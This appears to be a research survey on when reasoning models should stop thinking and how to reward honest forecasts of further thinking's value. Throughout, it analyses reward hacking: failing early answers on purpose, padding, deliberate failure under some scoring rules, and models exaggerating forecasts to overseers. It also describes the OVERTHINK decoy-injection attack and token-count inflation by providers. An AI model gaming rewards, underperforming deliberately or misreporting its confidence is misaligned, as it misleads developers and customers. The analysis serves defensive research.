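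Estimates can be calibrated at every checkpoint and still be too high on average at the points where a stopping rule acts on them. Suppose half of all chains are strong, with answers that are right 90% of the time, and half are weak, with answers that are right 30% of the time. At each checkpoint, the forecaster gets an independent clue about which kind of chain it is reading, and the clue is right 80% of the time. The calibrated estimate is 78% after a clue that the chain is strong and 42% after a clue that it is weak. If a rule checks each chain up to ten times and stops at the first 78%, it stops nearly all the strong chains but also 89% of the weak ones, because a misleading clue is likely to appear at least once in ten checks. The answers at those stops are right only 62% of the time.

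A forecaster that retained its earlier clues would avoid this error. Developers can at least detect it by measuring calibration only on the answers where the rule stops.

The same effect makes a rule stop too soon if it ends the chain when the estimated net gain from further thinking falls below zero. If every further stretch of thinking has a true net gain of three points, and the estimates have a standard deviation of three points, a single check wrongly ends the chain 16% of the time. Over ten checks, 82% of chains stop too soon. Overestimates do less harm because the rule can still stop at the next check.

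In the SVR experiments, a model stops once it is confident enough in its answer. Chen and colleagues varied the confidence threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 and found that wrong early stops were rarest at 0.85 and became more common above that. They suggest that a strict threshold makes the model continue past right answers and lose them. Selection may also contribute, because a model that keeps going gets more chances to produce a wrong answer with high confidence.

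Stopping rules based on confidence also have a poor record against simple alternatives. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) simulated rules that drop a chain when the model's confidence in its tokens falls, then take a vote among the remaining chains. On MATH-500, simply sampling fewer chains gave the best accuracy at every level of compute. On GSM8K, all the methods were within 0.6 points. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that none of the early-stopping rules they replayed improved accuracy while saving tokens. These results could come from selection or from confidence that contains little information to begin with.

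### Earning progress by starting badly

A model rewarded for improving on an earlier answer could increase its reward by making the earlier answer worse. Suppose developers have a model write a provisional answer and then a final one, and reward only the improvement. A model that is right 60% of the time at first and 80% at the end gets an average reward of 0.2. If its provisional answers were always wrong and its final answers were still right 80% of the time, it would get 0.8. GRPO would reinforce this even if the model didn't plan it, because attempts with bad provisional answers would tend to score above their group's average.

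Tests of honesty would not detect the problem, because after such training more thinking really would raise accuracy by 80 points, and a model that predicted this gain would be both calibrated and sincere. To detect it, developers would have to compare the model's early answers after training with its early answers before training.

The reward that De Sabbata and colleagues use in RaM subtracts log π(y | x), the log-probability of the correct answer without any thinking, so a worse immediate answer raises the reward. But the model gains nothing from this when training subtracts the average reward for the same question, because the term cancels. For example, suppose the log-probability of the correct answer is −3 without thinking, and −1 and −2 after two chains of equal length. Ignoring length, the rewards are 2 and 1, which are 0.5 above and below their average. If the log-probability without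 thinking fell to −5, the rewards would be 4 and 3, still 0.5 above and below their average. This protection would disappear if developers compared rewards across questions, because the questions that the model answered worst without thinking would then tend to have the highest rewards.

Qu and colleagues' progress bonus is protected in a different way. An earlier version of the model writes the text before each block, so the "before" accuracy is already fixed when training scores the block. Adding up the bonuses over a whole chain would also be safe, because the intermediate values cancel:

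(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + (p₃ − p₂) = p₃ − p₀

A drop in accuracy subtracts exactly as many points as the recovery adds. Counting only the gains would make the score exploitable. A chain whose accuracy goes from 50% to 20% to 80% would then score 60 points, twice as many as one that goes straight from 50% to 80%.

Li and colleagues do ignore losses, but they reward a step only for exceeding the best level reached so far, so both of those chains would earn the same. Their length penalty, however, depends on the change since the previous step. Suppose three steps share a penalty equally. If the second step instead lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by 1 and the third restores it, the shares become 24%, 67% and 9% (with τ = 1). The third step's share falls because it recovers what the second step lost. But each token is charged for its own step and every later one, so making the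 answer worse still raises the charge to the second step's tokens, from 67% to 76% of the penalty.

SVR is the closest to the provisional-answer example, since the model writes a full answer at each of three turns and gets a reward when a wrong answer becomes right. These are the totals over the three turns, using the published coefficients:

| Answers at the three turns | Reward for progress | Reward for being right |
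|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 0.6 | 1.5 to 3.0 |
| Wrong, right, right | 0.6 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 0.0 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Right, wrong, right | −0.5 | 1.0 to 2.0 |

The second reward is a range because shorter right answers earn more. Keeping a right answer earns the same 0.3 for progress as repairing a wrong one, so a model gains no extra progress reward by failing the first turn. The reward for being right makes early success the better option. Without these two terms, a model would gain by getting the first answer wrong. These calculations show where an incentive exists, but not whether any model has acted on it.

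### Padding

Models have learned to exploit rewards for length. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter medical model with a reward that fell with length for correct answers and rose with length for wrong ones. The reward for longer wrong answers was meant to encourage deeper reasoning, but the model began to repeat phrases instead.

For example, suppose a right answer earns 1 if it is short and 0.5 if it is long, while a wrong answer loses 1 if short and 0.5 if long. Padding then changes the expected reward by 0.5 minus the probability of being right, so it raises the expected reward whenever the model is less than 50% likely to be right, even if the extra tokens don't improve the answer. Adly and colleagues added a penalty for repeated three-word sequences, which can't catch padding that uses new words. Even with the penalty, the model produced meaningless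 phrases and filler for a period around step 526 of training, though it later recovered.

Developers usually can't measure how far such a reward differs from what they want, because nobody can calculate the true score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting where the true score can be calculated. In this setting, rules allow or block an AI agent's actions depending on ten features, such as which tool the agent is using and how it logged in. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain decisions by citing features, and its true score was high only if it cited the features that determined the decision and no others.

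They then trained the model on a "sufficiency" score, which checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Citing extra, irrelevant features doesn't lower this score. After 150 training steps, the sufficiency score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features when only three had determined the decision. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871, so the model could have learned to do better.

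The average explanation also got shorter, from 65 words to 57, so a length penalty would not have caught this padding. In ten further runs with different models and settings, training on the sufficiency score always gave a lower true score than training on the exact one, and the difference was statistically clear in seven. The differences ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, much smaller than the difference of about 0.22 in the original runs.

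An extra step rarely makes reasoning less sufficient, so a reward for "enough reasoning to support the answer" would have the same flaw, even though the experiment wasn't about when to stop thinking. The early-stopping audit described earlier scored how well a shortened chain justified its answer. That is a reasonable measurement, but training on it would probably produce longer chains whether or not the answers improved.

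Arunkumar and colleagues also offer a safeguard that takes fairly little work. Before training, they tested each score on pairs of constructed explanations whose true quality they knew. The sufficiency score ranked the worse explanation higher 21% of the time and tended to be too high, a combination that predicted padding. Scores that tended to be too low mostly slowed learning instead. Developers could test a progress reward in the same way, using chains with known amounts of useless text.

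### Decoy problems

Outsiders can make a model think longer without any access to it. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid laborious, unrelated problems in material that an application might retrieve, such as a web page. The model worked through the hidden problem in its reasoning, then answered the user's question as usual. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, OpenAI's o1 went from about 160 reasoning tokens to 7,440, a 46-fold increase, and answered every question correctly with or without the decoy. Such an attack would greatly increase the bill for whoever was paying for the tokens, even though the user would see a normal answer.

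The 46-fold figure is high partly because these questions normally need very little thought. On the other four sets of questions, the increase was only 6-fold to 13-fold. The decoy added between 6,300 and 7,300 tokens in every case, so it seems to add a roughly fixed amount of work. At λ = 0.00001, that work would have to raise accuracy by about seven percentage points to be worthwhile, and on the reading questions it could not raise accuracy at all.

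The attack also worked on programming agents. When the agent's instruction file contained a decoy, OpenCode used 12.7 times as many reasoning tokens as usual, Codex 4.3 times and Claude Code 2.8 times, and all the programs they wrote passed their tests. Newer models don't seem more resistant. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens per question, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

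In these cases, a model may be judging quite accurately that further thinking would help, but it would help solve the decoy rather than answer the user's question. A stopping rule based only on the user's question would indicate that the answer was not going to improve. The planted mistake in Zhou and colleagues' experiment had the opposite effect, because it made the current answer look bad when further thinking would repair it.

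The defenses Kumar and colleagues tested had serious drawbacks. Three commercial or open-source filters for malicious prompts flagged nothing, since each decoy is harmless by itself. Having another model rewrite the retrieved text kept token use to at most 1.5 times the normal level, but accuracy fell from 60% to between 40% and 50%. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the amount of thinking from the user's question alone, before the model reads anything untrusted. This should work well when the task's difficulty is clear from the question, but difficulty is hard to judge from a request such as "fix the bug in this code".

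*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) presents RADAR, which tracks how a model's attention moves between the prompt and its own text during reasoning, and intervenes when the pattern suggests uncontrolled reasoning. It treats excessive second-guessing and repetitive loops as separate failures, and is designed to leave useful reflection alone. RADAR needs access to the model's internals, so companies that run models can use it more easily than their customers can. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that don't depend on retrieved text. Some plant a hidden trigger during training, and others interfere with a model's ability to end its chain. A hard cap on tokens limits the damage from all of these attacks, though it also cuts off reasoning on some problems that need long chains.

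### Sellers paid by the token

A company that charges by the token earns more when its customers buy more thinking. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, analyzed this as a game in which a provider sets a price and a default amount of thinking. The customer can keep the default, choose another amount, or leave. They assume that accuracy rises with the number of thinking tokens, r, and gradually levels off:

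accuracy = D + A × (1 − e^(−br))

D is the accuracy without thinking, A is the most that thinking can add, and b controls how quickly the gains arrive. If a right answer is worth v, the customer's best choice is:

r = (1/b) × ln[ v × A × b / (price per token + cost of waiting per token) ]

They fitted the curve to two small reasoning models and chose plausible values for the economic quantities. In their main results, for Qwen3-8B, the default amount of thinking that was best for the provider was higher than the amount that was best for the customer on all five benchmarks. On two of them, a customer choosing freely at that price would have bought no thinking.

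Their figures for AIME 2025 imply that the customer would choose about 1,800 tokens, while the provider would set a default of about 4,200. The additional tokens raise accuracy from about 13% to 28%. That improvement is worth about 36 units of money to the customer but costs about 41 in payments and waiting. The customer accepts the loss because keeping the default saves the trouble of changing it, which is worth five units in their model. If that convenience were worth nothing, the customer would change the default, so it would have no effect.

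In this game, both sides know the accuracy curve, so neither can lie about it. Real customers often don't know it, and the formula shows what a provider could gain by misleading them. If the provider overstates A by 20%, a customer who was already going to buy some thinking will buy ln(1.2)/b more tokens, whatever the price. That is about 1,600 more tokens on AIME 2025, which nearly doubles the purchase, but only about 70 on grade-school mathematics, where accuracy rises quickly. The provider therefore gains most by exaggerating on hard problems, where customers also find the claim hardest to check.

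The incentive depends on how the company charges. Gundogan and colleagues find that a provider should set the smallest default customers will accept when extra tokens cost it more than they bring in, even after counting the benefit of more accurate answers. A flat monthly subscription can create this situation, and its seller would then gain by understating what more thinking could do. Companies also care about their reputations. Anthropic, for example, advises that gains above its default effort level are uneven, which goes against its immediate interest in selling tokens.

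Providers could also overcharge more crudely, by misreporting how many tokens they used. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a provider could report a four-token answer as seven tokens by claiming that the model had split the words differently. A provider could inflate the count further when the reasoning is hidden. *Token Inflation* (2026) tested how far a dishonest provider could raise its counts without being caught by three proposed auditing schemes. The average inflation reached 1,469% under one scheme, and 51% even when customers could read all the reasoning. These experiments show that such overcharging is possible, but not that any company does it.

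A provider could also make the model write more than it needs to. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) proposes a test that customers can run by adding an instruction that normally lengthens the output. If the provider is already lengthening it, the instruction has less effect than it should.

Checking the token count doesn't reveal an exaggerated estimate of what thinking is worth, because the model did produce the tokens. Customers with many similar tasks can protect themselves by comparing accuracy at two effort levels. For a single question, customers must rely mostly on what the provider or the model tells them.

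### What would change if a model had intentions

None of these problems requires the model to have goals. The winner's curse needs only random error, and training reinforces whatever scores well. With decoys and pricing, the attacker or the seller exploits the estimate deliberately. But some of the problems would get worse if a model had the goal of getting more computation or a higher reward.

Deliberate overstatement would affect selection the most. When errors are random, developers can correct for the winner's curse by making a fresh estimate at the chosen checkpoint, because the new error is independent of the old one. But a model that deliberately overstated its prospects would do so again in the fresh estimate. If the model knew the threshold, it could also report a figure just above that threshold every time.

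In ordinary training, a model must produce bad early answers by chance before the reward can reinforce them. A model that understood the reward could give bad early answers from the start, and give good ones whenever it suspected that developers were comparing it with an earlier version. It could also use padding that is harder to spot than repeated phrases. The cancellation in RaM would still hold, because no chain can change a term that is the same for every chain on that question.

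Decoys would change the least, because they already work on models that gain nothing from the extra tokens. Sales claims could become much more effective, because a model biased toward the seller could slightly exaggerate the value of further computation on each question, and exaggerate it more to the customers least likely to check. A provider's published advice is easier to police, since it is the same for everyone and outsiders can test it.

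## Which rewards make an honest estimate pay?

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. Such rules are easy to find for something like tomorrow's weather, which forecasters can't influence and everyone will observe. A reasoning model's forecasts are harder to score because the model can influence whether its own answer is right, and a low forecast may end the chain before anyone learns what more thinking would have achieved. Both problems can be solved, but solving the second uses extra tokens.

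### The Brier score

The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

score = −(r − Y)²

Here r is the reported probability, and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster assigns the event a probability of p, its expected score is:

expected score = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p)

The report affects only the first term, which is highest when r = p. For example, a model that is 70% sure of its answer expects a score of −0.21 if it reports 70%, −0.25 if it reports 90%, and −0.30 if it reports 100%. If the penalty were the distance between r and Y instead of the squared distance, the same model would expect −0.42 for reporting 70% and −0.30 for reporting 100%, so it would do best to exaggerate its confidence.

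### Failing on purpose

A weather forecaster can't affect the second term, p(1 − p), but a model can reduce it to zero by making sure its answer is wrong. Under the Brier score alone, a nonsense answer with a reported confidence of 0% gets a perfect score of 0, the same as a certainly correct answer reported at 100%. That is higher than the expected score of −0.21 for a model that tries its best and is 70% sure.

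Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this problem by adding the usual reward for a right answer. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes an answer and a confidence, and its reward is:

reward = Y − (r − Y)²

The added Y doesn't depend on r, so honest reporting is still best. With r = p, the expected reward is:

p − p(1 − p) = p²

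This rises steadily as p goes from 0 to 1, so the model always gains from a better chance of being right, and deliberate failure, which is worth zero, never beats an honest attempt. *RL-ARC* (2026), a newer method, still uses this reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several answers at once, each with its own confidence.

Some other proper scoring rules fail here. The logarithmic score is ln r for a right answer and ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. If developers add it to the reward for a right answer, an honest model expects p − H(p), where:

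H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

A model that is 40% sure then expects a reward of 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27, and could get almost zero by writing nonsense and reporting a confidence close to 0%. Below about 27%, a small improvement in the model's chances lowers its expected reward. For instance, going from 20% to 25% lowers it from −0.300 to −0.312.

| Reward | Expected value with honest reports | When deliberate failure pays |
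|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −p(1 − p) | Whenever the model isn't certain |
| Right answer, with Brier score (RLCR) | p² | Never |
| Right answer, with doubled Brier score | 2p² − p | Below 50% |
| Right answer, with logarithmic score | p − H(p) | Below about 65% |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out exactly which rewards are safe. Let f(r) be the reward for a right answer with reported confidence r, and g(r) the reward for a wrong one. Deliberate failure never pays, and honest reporting is always among the best choices, if and only if:

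- r × f′(r) + (1 − r) × g′(r) = 0 at every r
- f never falls and g never rises as r increases
- f is at least as high as g when r is close to zero

The first two conditions ensure honest reporting. The third rules out deliberate failure because an honest model's expected reward grows with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), the gap between the rewards for being right and being wrong. The gap is smallest at zero, so developers only have to check it there. RLCR just meets the third condition, with f(0) = g(0) = 0. Doubling the Brier term violates it by lowering f(0) to −1, and so does using the logarithmic score, which lowers f(0) to minus infinity. Developers can still use the logarithmic score with a weight of just under one fifth if they restrict reported confidence to between about 0.5% and 99.5%.

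Models respond to these incentives. Tan and colleagues trained a small model to answer questions after removing some of the source material. On the hardest questions, the model got 21% right when they rewarded only correctness and 20% with RLCR's reward, but 10% with the doubled Brier term and 2% with the logarithmic term.

RLCR can also be understood as an exam with a random penalty. A right answer earns 1, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). By Chow's rule, a student should answer only if more than t sure. The student states a confidence before learning t, and the examiner submits the answer only if that confidence is above t. The student does best by stating their true confidence, because overstating it could submit an answer with a negative expected score, and understating it could withhold one with a positive expected score. Tan and colleagues show that every safe reward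 is equivalent to a mixture of such exams, plus a starting amount that is at least as high for right answers as for wrong ones. RLCR's mixture has no starting amount and includes low values of t more often than high ones.

### What the reward does to thinking time

RLCR removes the reason to fail on purpose, but it also changes how much thinking is worthwhile. Under a reward for correctness alone, raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 20% adds ten points. Under RLCR it adds three, because p² rises from 0.01 to 0.04, while an improvement from 80% to 90% adds 17. If either improvement takes 5,000 tokens and λ is 0.00001, the penalty is five points. A model trained with RLCR and this token penalty should therefore make the second improvement and skip the first, although both raise accuracy by the same amount. It would stop too soon on hard problems and check its work too much on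 easy ones.

Developers can mostly avoid this by giving the Brier term less weight. At one tenth of the weight, the two improvements are worth 9.3 and 10.7 points. Honest reporting is still best, but the penalty for a dishonest report is also a tenth as large.

A model has to estimate the value of further thinking before it finishes, and scoring these estimates can weaken its incentive to answer correctly. Suppose it forecasts partway through that it will succeed with probability r. Under RLCR, the reward for a right final answer is then 2r higher than for a wrong one, a difference of only 0.1 after a forecast of 5%. If developers score eight such forecasts in one chain and give each the full weight, a right answer can get a lower reward than a wrong one. With all eight at 30%, a right answer gets −2.92 and a wrong one −0.72. To prevent this, the weights on all the forecasts for an answer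 must add up to no more than the reward for getting it right.

### Estimates that nobody checks

So far, every chain has ended with an answer that a program can mark. But suppose a system asks the model partway through for the probability that its final answer will be correct, continues only if that forecast is at least 50%, and gives a Brier score only to the chains it continues. A model that honestly reports 50% has an expected score of −0.25. If it reports less than 50%, the chain ends, nobody checks the forecast, and the score is 0. Since the Brier score is never positive, the model can get the highest possible score by always reporting less than 50%.

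A bonus for continuing can reverse the problem by rewarding overestimates. If the bonus adds 1 to the score of every continued chain, a model that estimates a 10% chance of success scores 0 if it reports 10%, but has an expected score of 0.75 if it reports 50%. No such bonus can make low forecasts informative, because forecasts of 10% and 40% both stop the chain and receive the same score.

The same difficulty arises in decision markets, where experts forecast the result of each possible action and a decision maker then picks the one that looks best. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. The market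 pays experts for improving the forecast for whichever option the company chooses. If the expert reports both chances honestly, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert is honest about solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

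They prove that a market can make honest forecasts strictly the best choice only if the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen. Otherwise, forecasters have no reason to be accurate about actions the decision maker will never take. The requirement is almost as strict for a single forecaster, the case studied earlier in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011).

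One way around this problem is to ask only for a recommendation and reward the forecaster according to the outcome. For a chain of thought, this is the usual reward for a right answer minus a penalty for tokens, which encourages good stopping but doesn't produce an estimate. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer that limits what else this approach can elicit. When forecasts determine the decision, the decision maker can also get an honest estimate of the recommended action's value, but not of the alternatives' values. The value of computation requires both, because it compares an action with its alternative. If the model recommends continuing, we can easily find out what stopping would have achieved by making a copy of the chain answer at once, but if it recommends stopping, the benefit of continuing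 stays unknown.

### Continuing at random

The solution in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, is to take every action with some probability and divide the score by that probability. In a chain of thought, the system would continue with probability d, which may depend on the forecast, and score the forecast only if it continues:

expected score = d × (1/d) × [−(r − p)² − p(1 − p)]

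The d cancels, so the model can't improve its score by getting the chain stopped. An honest forecast of 50% has an expected score of −0.25 whether the system always continues, or continues one time in ten and applies a penalty ten times as large.

Chen, Kash and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each test. Students will neglect the questions that the assistant rarely marks, unless those questions count for proportionally more when they are marked. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, add that forecasters don't need to know the probabilities, as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen.

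This uses extra tokens and makes the scores noisier. For example, a model might honestly report 50% when the system would otherwise stop and finishing the chain would take another 5,000 tokens.

| Chance of continuing anyway | Average extra tokens | Score if the chain continues | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 500 | −2.5 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 50 | −25 | 2.49 |

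The average score is −0.25 in every row. Reducing the chance from 10% to 1% saves 90% of the extra tokens per forecast, but it makes the variance 11 times as large. Training would need about 11 times as many forecasts to measure the average equally well, which uses up the saving. Rare large penalties also work badly with GRPO. If one attempt in a group of eight gets −25 and the other seven get ones and zeros, the group's average is below −2, so GRPO would reinforce all seven, including the wrong ones.

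Chen, Kash and colleagues worry that decision makers won't keep their promise to randomize, since no manager wants to hire the slower of two developers just to keep the forecasts honest. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) similarly objects that randomizing forces people to take actions they expect to be worse. Both objections are weaker for a chain of thought, because a program can reliably choose at random and continuing a chain unnecessarily usually wastes only some tokens.

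### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

Randomizing works if the forecaster's score is its only reward. But a model may also gain from the decision itself, for instance if more tokens raise its chance of earning the reward for a right answer. Lovén and colleagues analyze a similar conflict, in which an AI agent reports its confidence and may act only if an overseer approves.

Suppose approval is worth s to the agent and requires a report of at least τ. Under a Brier score, raising the report from the honest estimate p to τ lowers the agent's expected score by (τ − p)², so exaggeration benefits the agent whenever this loss is less than s. If s is 0.04, the agent will exaggerate by up to 20 percentage points to reach the threshold. If the chance of approval instead rises one-for-one with the report, the agent's best report is p + s/2, which is only two points too high. This suggests that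 a gradual rule is safer, though Lovén and colleagues prove that a sharp threshold is the best rule for the overseer under some conditions.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes paying forecasters in a way that cancels their stake. A mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor sets a payment that, together with the forecaster's private benefit, adds up to a proper score:

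payment = −(r − Y)² − the forecaster's benefit from the decision

If moving the ceremony indoors is worth 0.04 to the forecaster, the mayor pays 0.04 less whenever it moves. The mayor has to know the size of this benefit, but Boutilier shows that small mistakes about it do limited harm, and even less if the score penalizes errors more heavily near the threshold. With an ordinary Brier score, misjudging the benefit by 0.01 still leaves the forecaster room to exaggerate by up to ten percentage points.

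Developers write the model's reward, so they know more about its stake than the mayor does about the forecaster's. But if the stake is the reward for a right answer, subtracting it would leave the model with no reason to solve the problem. Developers could instead divide the credit, so that the tokens stating the forecast are rewarded only for its score and the other tokens only for a right answer. A separate forecaster, such as Re-FORC's adapter, separates the two roles more fully because it gains nothing from extra tokens. Lovén and colleagues also propose separating roles.

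The mayor also learns whether it rained, regardless of where the ceremony was held, but nobody learns how a stopped chain would have ended. Boutilier's rule would therefore have to be combined with random continuation or something similar.

### Two forecasters in competition

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids randomizing by making forecasters compete. A single forecaster has a reason to steer decisions towards the action whose outcome is easiest to predict. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another only a quarter of the time. Under the logarithmic score, an honest forecaster expects a score of −0.69 when the decision maker takes the better action. If the forecaster instead claims that this action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker takes the worse one, and the forecaster expects a higher score of −0.56.

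Hudson rewards each of two forecasters with its own score minus the other's. If the decision maker moves to a more predictable action, both scores rise equally, so neither forecaster gains. For each action, the decision maker believes the more favourable of the two forecasts, then takes the action that looks best. Hudson proves that in equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing its report alone, the decision maker always takes the truly best action and both forecasts for that action are honest.

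This would help with low estimates that nobody checks. If two forecasters both give a chain a 5% chance of success when the true figure is 60%, either could report 60% instead, get the chain continued, and expect to beat the other by 0.30 under the Brier score.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters have the true probabilities. When they don't, a better-informed forecaster has an incentive to steer the decision maker towards an action on which it can outscore the others. Suppose continuing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 30%. One forecaster correctly estimates the chance at 25%, and the other estimates it at 10%. If both report their estimates honestly, the chain stops and both get zero. If the first reports 30% instead, the chain continues and the first beats the second by 0.02 on average. Two copies of one forecaster reading the same activations would have nearly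 the same information, so they should come closer to meeting the assumption.

The forecast for an action that the decision maker rejects can still be wrong if the error is too small to change the decision. This hardly matters when the token price is fixed. But a user with a lower token price needs to know how much the model could still gain by continuing, and the competition gives little reason to report that accurately.

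*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) has several forecasters report at once, so none can be sure which decision will follow. This uncertainty serves the same purpose as randomization, even though the decision maker follows a fixed rule. It would be hard to reproduce with copies of one model, because they can predict each other's reports well.

### Seeing both outcomes

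*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats random choice, compensation and zero-sum scoring as interchangeable ways to obtain an outcome that doesn't depend on the forecaster's advice. A chain of thought offers a more direct way because both options can be tried from the same starting point, which a company choosing between solar and wind can't do. A system can save the chain at the moment of the forecast, make one copy answer immediately, and let another continue, much as Zhou and colleagues did to measure how often models lose right answers. Both outcomes are then visible, and the user can still get the answer that the stopping rule would have given.

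Testing what happens if a chain stops takes little compute, because the copy only has to write an answer. Testing what happens if it continues takes as much compute as the thinking that the rule was meant to save, so developers would probably branch only a sample of the chains. If they choose the sample at random before they see the forecasts, and score only that sample, every forecast is equally likely to be checked and the scores need no weighting. Checking one chain in ten would add 500 tokens on average in the earlier example, the same as continuing at random 10% of the time. The scores would be just as noisy for the same number of tokens, but no user would have to wait for a chain that should have stopped.

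With both outcomes available, developers can score the estimated gain directly. If G is the forecast of how much accuracy will rise, the score is:

−[G − (Y_later − Y_now)]²

Squared error works for averages as well as probabilities, so a model scored with it does best by reporting the expected gain. The model must also earn a reward for getting the early answer right. Otherwise, it could get that answer wrong on purpose to make the gain easier to predict.

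Branching therefore seems the best choice for training, because it needs neither an honest rival nor a known stake. Random continuation would suit systems that can't copy a chain, and zero-sum scoring would suit developers who don't have the compute for the extra tokens and mainly want good decisions. All three methods require someone to know the right answer eventually, so developers can't use them to score most of the questions that users ask.

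Even a perfect scoring rule gives only a weak incentive to estimate accurately the small gains that matter for deciding when to stop. Under the Brier score, an error of three percentage points adds an average penalty of 0.0009, equal to the penalty for 90 tokens at λ = 0.00001. Another 1,000 tokens often improve accuracy by only a few points, so a model that always reported no gain would lose very little reward. When the reward applies to the whole chain, developers can't simply give the forecast more weight, because too much weight would again reward deliberate failure.

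Dividing the credit would remove that limit, but the forecast stays in the text and can affect what the model writes next. A model that has just written "5%" may stop trying, and the forecast would earn a good score for a failure it helped to cause. Hudson discusses this as performative prediction. Developers could prevent it by deleting the forecast from the saved chain before the copy continues.

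## Do estimates stay honest during reinforcement learning?

A scoring rule determines which report earns the most reward, but a model still has to learn to give that report while training changes how it reasons. The evidence on whether models learn this is mixed, and it comes from confidence in answers and from verdicts such as "I don't know". Training on correctness alone leaves models very overconfident in their mistakes. Scoring confidence separately removes much of this overconfidence, usually with little loss of accuracy. But if training rewards a verdict that nobody checks, honest verdicts can almost disappear within 40 training steps.

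### What training on correctness does to confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. They measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to its own text. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which covers only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

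Over the same training, however, the ordinary calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. For example, if a model is always 95% confident and its accuracy rises from 49% to 60%, its calibration error falls from 46 points to 35, even though its confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers.

The confidence the model stated in words shows this more clearly. Its calibration error also fell, from 0.435 to 0.372, but the stated confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Before training, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 61% of the time, and afterwards only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

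The lower calibration error doesn't carry over to unfamiliar subjects. In the *RL-ARC* experiments, training on mathematics with a reward only for correctness reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on mathematics from 0.42 to 0.32. On other subjects, including factual questions, the error rose from 0.34 to 0.48, while accuracy fell from 51.4% to 47.2%.

The reward allows a model to become certain of one chain of reasoning because it depends only on the answer. The expected reward on a problem is the total probability of all the chains that end correctly, so a model has the same expected reward whether it divides its probability among ten right chains or puts it all on one. By this reasoning, the reward permits certainty but doesn't require it, whereas Ma and colleagues argue that the best solution always puts all the probability on one chain. GRPO probably pushes the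 model towards certainty, because it keeps reinforcing the right chains that the model already tends to produce. The model can then be just as certain on a new problem where its favored chain is wrong.

If the model writes a confidence during training, GRPO reinforces that number along with the rest of the chain. Chains with a stated confidence of 95% are usually right more often than chains with 60%, so GRPO reinforces "95%" more often, and the model may start writing it after wrong answers too.

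### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

RLCR, which adds a Brier score to the reward for a right answer, reduced the calibration error in these tests from 0.372 to 0.139. Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward like this damages accuracy, because the two goals conflict when a model is overconfident. Training for accuracy makes confident chains more likely, since they are right more often than hesitant ones, but training for calibration makes them less likely, since average confidence is already too high.

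Their results only partly support this. RLCR scored lower than GRPO on two AIME sets of 30 problems each, with 32.8% against 40.0% on AIME 2024. On the other three benchmarks, it scored higher than GRPO when GRPO had to state a confidence, and the average difference was less than one point. GRPO scored three points higher when it didn't have to state a confidence, so asking for one may have reduced accuracy more than scoring it did.

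The researchers' own method, DCPO, rewards the stated confidence only for calibration and everything else only for correctness. It averaged 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128. When they removed this separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the error rose to 0.258. On programming problems, DCPO was as accurate as GRPO and reduced the calibration error from 0.287 to 0.175. OpenAI's December 2025 work on confessions also rewards a model's self-report separately from its answer.

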